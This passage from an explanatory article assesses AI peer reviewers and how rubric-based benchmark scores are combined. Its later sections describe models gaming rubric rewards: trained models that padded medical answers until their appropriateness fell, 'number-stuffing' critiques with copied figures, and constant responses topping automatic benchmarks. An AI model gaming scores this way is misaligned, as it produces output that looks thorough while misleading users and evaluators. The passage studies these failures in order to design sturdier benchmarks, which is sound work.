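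The choice of model matters at least as much as the method. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers and gave three leading models the same prompt. Their detection rates differed by about 50 percentage points, so a detection rate reported for "AI reviewers" means little without the name of the model.

Human reviewers do poorly on this kind of test. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. People may do better with more time or a more obvious flaw, but a model that misses 40% of planted errors isn't necessarily worse than the reviewer it would assist.

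Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that review chip design code, found that artificial bugs hid some of the models' failures and recommends using real defects where possible. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in ordinary papers.

### Severe verdicts and missed flaws

A model's reviews could seem demanding even if the model detects little about the paper. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) collected 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models, two proprietary and two with downloadable weights, reviewed every article under a blinded protocol. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection.

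The rate of severe verdicts ranged from 17.5% for the most lenient model to 100% for the harshest. Those two models account for 235 of the 605 severe verdicts, so the other two must have averaged 92.5%. Three of the four models gave severe verdicts to most of what they reviewed, even though all of it had passed review at a leading journal.

Hamroun also gave the models versions of the articles with one planted flaw in the methods or statistics, chosen to suit the field. Detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

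A severe verdict that a model gives to every article resembles Memo A's advice, because it would be the same whatever the article contained. How much a verdict tells an editor depends on how often the model sends back flawed papers (a) and sound ones (b). When the model sends a paper back, the odds that the paper is flawed change as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

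Suppose 20 of 100 papers are flawed, so the odds that a paper is flawed are 1 to 4. A model that sends back every paper has a = b = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the editor learns nothing. A model that sends back 60% of the flawed papers and 15% of the sound ones returns 12 of each, so the odds that a returned paper is flawed are 1 to 1.

Leniency can be equally uninformative. In *All accept no reject* (2026), six OpenAI models assessed 137 manuscripts. Two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted papers at about the human rate of 67%, while others accepted more than 98%. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from people. Severity seems to depend largely on the model and its instructions, so it is a poor sign of careful reading.

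Hamroun's design can't show how many of the severe verdicts were wrong, so 75.6% isn't a false alarm rate. An article in *Nature* can still have flaws, and a reviewer could reasonably ask for major changes to a paper that an editor chose to publish. A review that missed the planted flaw may still have found a real one.

Verdicts and detection rates also don't show whether the comments were generic. A model could recommend rejecting every article and still give a different, well-grounded reason each time. Testing for generic comments requires comparing them across articles, as in a shuffle test, or checking them against the text.

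### False alarms

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* comes closer to measuring false alarms because it also ran each system on clean copies of the papers. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematics produced the most false alarms.

When faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 10 of 200 papers contain a certain kind of error, and a system detects 70% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other papers. It will correctly flag 7 papers and wrongly flag 19, so most of the objections authors have to answer will be mistaken.

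Less capable models have done much worse. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three open models the full texts of articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained clear errors. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases of error, both too complex to settle. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal, which again suggests that the models were giving default answers rather than responding to the content of each article.

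*RTLReviewBench* found the same imbalance in hardware code, where models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking models for their reasoning before their verdict helped more than any other change the researchers tried. They advise teams to verify a reviewer's explanations, especially when the reviewer rejects often.

### AI reviews against paid experts

The most favorable results for AI reviewers come from a comparison with unusually good human reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, studied 124 papers and 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

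Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it received the paper and the human reviewers' instructions, with no tools. In the other, it received a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and use of sources. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if the model chose it both times. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews won in every area by wide margins.

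The most relevant result for grounding is from a separate check of each review's claims against the manuscript, in which the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources. The AI reviews are unlikely to have done well just by being vague, which can also keep errors low, since the judge also preferred them on methods and weaknesses.

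Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with people's scores. An AI judge may therefore prefer an AI review because it raises the points the judge itself would have raised. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Heng Li (2026) makes this objection to King and Worthington's study.

King and Worthington used another company's model as the judge and tested the effect of style by rewriting the human reviews to sound like the AI's. These precautions only partly answer the objection. Models from different companies can share habits, so agreement between judges is weak evidence, and rewriting a review changes its wording but not which criticisms it makes.

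They also asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing which reviews were written by AI. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Li objects that editors who haven't read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't evaluate a review's scientific depth.

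GPT-5.5 had a similar limitation at first, because it received only the two reviews for its overall ranking. In a later check, it also received the manuscript and preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. This makes it less likely that it preferred the AI reviews because of details that didn't match the papers. Still, the human editors hadn't studied the papers, so no person who had studied them compared the two reviews. The scientists' ratings in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* partly fill this gap, but they cover individual criticisms, not which review was better overall.

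Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Li cites a third study, in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. The studies used different models, prompts and judges, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

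King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers, so the AI's advantage could come from finding faults that matter or from explaining many smaller ones clearly.

### AI reviews at a large conference

Biswas and colleagues tested their staged system at AAAI-26, where each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and cost less than $1 per paper.

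Authors, reviewers and senior committee members could then rate AI and human reviews, and the researchers received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average ratings favored the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The published differences include:

| How AI reviews compared with human ones | Difference |
|---|---|
| Better at identifying technical errors | 0.67 |
| Better at raising points not previously considered | 0.61 |
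| Better at suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 |
| Better at suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 |
| More thorough | 0.48 |
| More likely to overemphasize minor issues | 0.38 |
| More likely to contain technical errors | 0.22 |
| More likely to include wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 |

The two ratings for technical errors are the most relevant to grounding. Respondents thought the AI reviews found more errors in the papers but also made more errors of their own. A longer review with more criticisms could do both. King and Worthington's lower rate of incorrect claims doesn't contradict this, because they tested a different model and divided the errors by the number of claims.

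None of the criteria in the table covers whether a comment would fit other papers. Authors would struggle to judge this because they see only the reviews of their own papers, much as Forer's students saw only their own sketches.

The respondents were also volunteers. Authors sent only 575 responses about AI reviews, at most one for every 40 papers. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

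Other answers suggest that AI reviews add to human ones without replacing them. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

A model can also help human reviewers improve their own comments. Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized study at ICLR 2025, where an AI system gave reviewers feedback on their comments. Baumann and colleagues report that the study covered more than 20,000 reviews and that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) cites the study as evidence that such feedback can make comments more specific and easier to act on.

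Because the study assigned feedback to reviewers at random, it is good evidence that the feedback caused the revisions. The revised reviews were more specific, but that doesn't prove they identified more real faults. Li considers this use of AI promising and suggests that journals adopt it, but notes that it isn't evidence for letting models write reviews alone.

### Minor faults and important ones

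A correct, grounded comment can still waste an author's time. In written feedback from AAAI-26, people most often complained that AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. They also complained about nitpicking and excessive length.

The SPECS results fit this complaint. The full system did worst on faults of significance. The stage dedicated to significance found 82 of the 154 faults (53.3%), but the final reviews identified only 69 (44.8%). The system failed to clearly report some important problems it had already found, so its weakness was partly in choosing what to report. Testing the accuracy of each comment wouldn't reveal this.

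Li argues that the burden of minor comments depends on the review process. Journals usually require authors to answer every comment, and Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper. The AAAI-26 authors didn't have to answer the AI reviews point by point, so they may have tolerated long reviews better than journal authors would. Li also acknowledges that authors might prefer whichever review requires less work. According to Li, no study has yet tested AI reviews in a realistic journal process.

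One remedy is to make fewer comments. CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) compares its own tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, with two others on a benchmark of 78 papers. Precision here is the share of a tool's comments that the benchmark counts as good. The last two columns are rough estimates, found by multiplying the average number of comments by the precision:

| Tool | Comments per review | Precision | Good comments | Other comments |
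|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The shortest reviews contain almost no comments an author could ignore, but they also contain the fewest good ones. An author preparing a draft might accept eight poor comments in exchange for six more good ones, but one who must answer every comment might not. The winning tool's developers reported these figures, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

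### What people and models criticize

Yang and colleagues examined which kinds of faults people and models raise. They had Gemma3-27B, an open model well behind the leading ones, review 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They split its reviews and the human ones into separate weaknesses and questions, and had the same model label each.

One label for weaknesses recorded whether the criticism was high-level (about the paper's ideas, contribution or awareness of its own limits) or local (about facts or procedures). Another, based on Toulmin's model of argument, scored how fully the reviewer had argued the point. A bare claim scored 1, and adding data raised the score to 2, reasoning that linked the data to the claim to 3, wider backing to 4, and an answer to counterarguments to 5.

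The researchers also tried an expert prompt on 600 of the papers, telling the model to consider how important the problem was, whether the evidence supported the claims, and other concerns typical of experts.

| Measure | Human reviews | Standard prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that are high-level | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Average depth of argument (1–5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
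| Weaknesses that are both high-level and reasoned | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
| Questions that guide a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

With the standard prompt, the model argued its points slightly more fully than people did but spent less of its criticism on high-level problems. The expert prompt closed less than half of that gap. It mainly led the model to argue its points even more fully, taking it much further beyond the human level. It also made the model's questions less useful for revising the paper.

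A rubric that rewarded reasons and evidence would score this as a large improvement, although the model had only slightly changed what it criticized. Human reviews aren't an ideal standard either, since reviewers often make claims without explaining them. When a model gives its reasons, its criticisms are at least easier to check.

The size of these differences is uncertain because Gemma's labels agreed only weakly with human annotators' labels on whether a weakness included reasoning (kappa 0.31). Qwen3-32B, another open model, agreed more closely (kappa 0.73), and most of the differences kept the same direction when the researchers used it instead of Gemma.

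The labels also don't measure whether a criticism is true. Memo C's complaint about strict credit would probably score 3 for depth, while the correct but bare remark that "receivables grew much faster than revenue" would score 1.

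## Combining the measures into one benchmark score

Every measure described so far passes some bad memos, so a benchmark needs several of them. It usually also needs a single score for ranking each system. The rule for combining the measures determines whether a high score for tidy headings can offset a low score for missing analysis.

### How easy criteria make up for missing ones

Suppose a benchmark scores memos from 0 to 1 on each of four components: structure, standard topics, grounding and specificity. Structure means headings and format. Standard topics are subjects that most company memos mention, such as risks, customers and working capital. Grounding and specificity have their usual meanings. The judge has the company's accounts, and the weights and scores are invented.

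| Component | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Memo D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard topics | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Grounding | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Specificity | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Memo A's weighted average is

$$0.3 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.59$$

Almost all of this comes from structure and standard topics. This is compensation, where points from easy criteria replace the points lost on a critical one. If the paragraph of Memo D that compares receivables, revenue and cash were submitted alone, without headings, and scored 0, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9 on the four components, its average would be 0.44. The benchmark would then rank advice that someone could write without opening the accounts above the most useful paragraph in any of the memos.

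Changing the weights helps only partly. If grounding and specificity are weighted 0.4 each and the other measures 0.1 each, Memo A's score falls to 0.23. But Memo C still comes second, at 0.61, because its high specificity now makes up for its poor grounding.

A criterion's influence on the total score can also differ from its stated weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus its average score for those that don't. The criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. A judge can easily tell whether headings are present, so their gain might be close to 1. If the same judge gives an average of 0.9 to memos that explain the cash position and 0.6 to memos that don't, the gain is only 0.3, and the explanation has less than a third of the influence of an equally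 weighted check for headings. Equalizing the gains can make rankings worse. In the paper, doing so with the true labels reduced the share of response sets that one judge ranked perfectly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors.

### Three rules compared

One alternative is to require a memo to meet every critical criterion. The memo keeps its weighted average only if grounding and specificity both reach 0.5, and otherwise scores 0. Another alternative is to use the lowest of the four component scores.

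| Text | Weighted average | Group must hold | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo A | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Memo B | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Memo C | 0.73 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Memo D | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| Memo D's main paragraph alone | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

Both alternatives put Memo D far ahead of the other memos. They differ on the paragraph without headings, which scores 0 under the minimum because that rule penalizes missing headings as heavily as invented figures. Under the group rule, headings and standard topics still raise a good memo from 0.44 to 0.92, but they add nothing to the score of a memo that fails on grounding. A benchmark could also apply the minimum more narrowly, as Fan and Yoon do with their three scores for a single criterion.

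*Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, includes a test for deciding which criteria belong in the group. If a response could fully meet a criterion and still be wrong about the central question, that criterion gets a minor weight at most. Requirements to have four headings or cite three figures clearly fall into this class.

A coding benchmark already combines these ideas. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, grade changes to software with weighted criteria and two kinds of stricter rule. Failing a "gate", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, reduces the score to 0. Failing a "blocker" caps the score at a level below full credit, for example 0.60. If c_k is the score on criterion k and κ is the cap, the result is

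$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_k w_k c_k,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if only a blocker fails} \\ \sum_k w_k c_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weighted criteria preserve differences that a pass-or-fail grade would hide. Four of the seven models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. Capping a memo's score would similarly distinguish a poor memo from an empty page.

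Minimum scores for each component matter less when the required average is already high. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes a piece of work only if it averages at least 85% and scores at least 3 out of 5 on every component. Dropping the second condition would have raised the pass rate only from 31.72% to 32.06%, because work with a weak component rarely averaged 85%. Memo C's 0.73 would also fall below the 85% threshold. Averaging is most dangerous when a benchmark ranks systems by their average, or when the average is used as a training reward.

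### Training on a sum of criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether models learn to exploit compensation. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with roughly 30 criteria each, using a weighted sum as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage uses the criteria written for each question, which resemble the ones in training. Appropriateness uses separate physician-written criteria, held out of training, to judge whether the answer makes the right decision for the specific patient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

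Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was to avoid wording that could distract the user from seeking care.

The paper's explanation is that a weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed value, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids can earn as much as a correct decision about emergency care, and the model can write the reminder without any clinical reasoning. The researchers checked this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

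| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups that must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its key recommendation, gain one empty mention and come out ahead.

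The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups. If q_i is 1 when the answer complies with criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{i \in g} q_i}{\sum_g W_g}$$

where W_g is the total weight of the criteria in group g. The product is 0 if any criterion in the group fails. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the whole group, such as presenting the case as non-urgent.

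Because ProRubric changes the wording as well as the rule, the most informative results come from versions that kept every criterion word for word. Each row with training is an average of three runs:

| Training reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
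| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score recovered slightly more, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single rating worked somewhat better than a weighted average. Shortening the answers by 42% and changing the weights had almost no effect. A strong penalty for departing from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the model from learning, since coverage reached only 28.4. Fine-tuning on good answers from the same rubric collection, without a reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training material did not cause the loss.

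This is good evidence that the rule for combining criteria matters. It is weaker evidence for all-or-nothing rules, because a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group did about as well (36.3). Under the better rules, no criterion earns points on its own. None of these rules restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material can raise the score, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

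Mahmoud and colleagues blamed a similar decline on what rubrics leave out, and one result also supports their explanation. Adding one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking raised the weighted-sum model's score from 26.0 to 34.2. That is nearly as much as grouping achieved, though the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. Adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1, so the two explanations seem complementary.

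The pattern also depends on the task. Changing only the rule helped in general dialogue but recovered at most 3.2 points in science, where ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. In writing tasks, training on the weighted sum improved appropriateness by 16.0 points. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the literature, ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9). None of these experiments involved critiques of a supplied document. The medical cases are only an analogy for a memo for a lender, where one missed point can also make the rest worthless.

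### What strict rules cost

Strict rules turn a judge's small errors into failed memos. If three required checks each wrongly fail a good memo 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the share of good memos that fail is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

or about 27%. The share is lower if the checks tend to fail the same memos.

An LLM judge can wrongly fail an answer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an answer that correctly explained a filter for public code. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the judge, failed the answer because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. That mistake lowers a weighted average by a few points, but under a strict rule it can reduce the whole score to zero.

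Huang and colleagues tested a judge that checks claims against the cited pages. It caught 90.7% of planted grounding faults, compared with 83.1% for a judge with only the rubric, but it also rejected 14 of 120 unaltered claims (11.7%). If a checker wrongly rejected each of Memo D's six figures at that rate, independently, it would reject at least one of them 53% of the time. Requiring only half of the figures to pass would reduce the chance of failing Memo D to well under 1%, but Memo C would then pass with one correct figure out of two. A better grounding score would therefore give most weight to the figures on which the memo's conclusion depends.

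Some benchmarks relax their strict rules for this reason. Huang and colleagues let the judge weigh a failed check instead of failing the work automatically, since a page that won't load may matter little. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward to a response that fails an essential criterion, but tolerates a response that partly meets it.

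Strict scoring can also remove the differences in reward that training depends on. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria into one group, every response within a set received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets, so training had nothing to reinforce in those sets.

Comments about omissions are especially likely to be marked as ungrounded by mistake. Suppose a memo objects that the accounts support the claim of cash-generative growth but don't show how long customers' bills have been overdue. A grounding check that looks for a matching figure would fail this comment, even though the comment names both the claim and the missing item. *Rubricon* warns that if a criterion demands specific content and the judge has no source of truth, the judge will "reward hallucination and punish responses that flag the gap."

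### Control texts

Benchmark designers can measure how much credit their scoring rules give to ungrounded text by deliberately grading some. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) took a similar approach and showed that giving the same response to every prompt achieved top-ranked results on three automatic benchmarks.

Three controls suit critiques:

| Control text | What a high score would reveal |
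|---|---|
| One fixed memo, submitted for every source | The benchmark rewards generic advice |
| A system's own memos, paired with the wrong sources | The grade doesn't depend on the source |
| The same memos with their source content deleted | The judge credits content that isn't there |

The second control is a shuffle test, and the third is a version of the deletion test. The fixed memo should be the best generic memo the developers can write, because a weak one would make the benchmark look better than it is.

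Even an empty response can earn points. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of questions about spreadsheets, sorts its 791 criteria by form. Some apply only if the answer mentions a certain item, and others only forbid a named error. By the paper's count, an empty response would meet 263 of the criteria, or a third. It would still pass no task, because passing requires meeting every criterion and each rubric requires some content.

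Controls should include good texts too. Before Vrdoljak and colleagues release a task, the expert's solution must score 1, while the untouched code and a change that adds only a comment must each score 0. For 35 of the 100 tasks, they also check that the grader accepts a different but valid solution. The equivalent for memos would be an expert's memo, a second memo that raises another real problem, and one whose main point is an omission. If the benchmark gives any of these memos a failing score, its rules are too strict.

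### The margin over the controls

A benchmark could report how far a system scores above the best of its ungrounded controls. If S is the system's average score and the other terms are the average scores of the three controls, the margin is

$$M = S - \max(S_{\text{fixed}},\ S_{\text{mismatched}},\ S_{\text{deleted}})$$

This proposal combines practices from several benchmarks and is not an established standard. It would need testing against expert rankings before anyone relied on it.

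Suppose four systems write memos like A, B, C and D for every company, the fixed memo is Memo A, and the benchmark uses the weighted average. Pairing a memo with the wrong accounts reduces its grounding to 0, and deleting its source content also removes its specificity.

| System | Score | Fixed memo | Wrong accounts | Content deleted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0 |
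| B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

System A's score of 0.59 becomes a margin of 0, and System C no longer comes second. Under the group rule, a perfect judge would give all the controls 0 and System D a margin of 0.92. An imperfect judge would narrow that margin. If it wrongly failed 19% of System D's memos and wrongly passed 15% of the mismatched ones, the averages would be about 0.75 and 0.11, leaving a margin of 0.64.

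The margin shouldn't replace the other numbers. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, reports both the share of tasks completed in full and the average score. A critique benchmark could likewise publish the pass rate, the average for each component and every control score, so readers can see where the points came from.

### Number-stuffing

A model trained on this score may learn to get around it. The easiest way is number-stuffing, which means adding figures from the source without analyzing them. Copied figures alone would fail the group rule, as Memo B does, because they don't identify a problem. But a model could learn to add a stock complaint to each line, such as "Receivables changed from 5.0m to 9.0m, and management should explain why." That sentence has the right figures, clearly refers to one line and sounds critical.

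Suppose a memo made of such sentences scores 1.0 for structure, 0.9 for standard topics, 1.0 for grounding and 0.6 for specificity. It passes the group rule with an average of 0.89, close to Memo D's 0.92. Its margin over the three controls is 0.20, the same as Memo D's under the weighted average, because its figures also stop matching when someone swaps the accounts.

The developers could expose this by adding a fourth control, written by a short program that inserts each company's figures into fixed sentences. If that text scores 0.89, Memo D's lead over the best control shrinks to 0.03, and they know their specificity check is too easy to satisfy.

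Penalizing complaints about sound lines would address the cause. More than half of the rubrics in *GDP.xlsx* require an answer to include every correct item and nothing else. A critique benchmark could similarly plant a fault in one line, have experts confirm that certain other lines are sound, and mark down memos that criticize those lines. A memo that repeated the stock complaint would then lose points for every sound line it criticized. The penalty should cover only lines that experts have checked, or it would punish critics for finding real problems that nobody expected.

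Developers can also search for such tricks before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (2026), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, one model writes a response that earns full marks under a rubric but contains a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric until the response loses marks. After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The tests used general questions, mathematics and code, so they don't show how well the method would find number-stuffing in critiques.

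Some tests should stay out of the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the coverage score kept improving while the answers got worse on criteria that training never used. A benchmark could reserve a set of planted faults for evaluation and replace them regularly, so that a model can raise its score on them only by finding errors in sources it hasn't seen.
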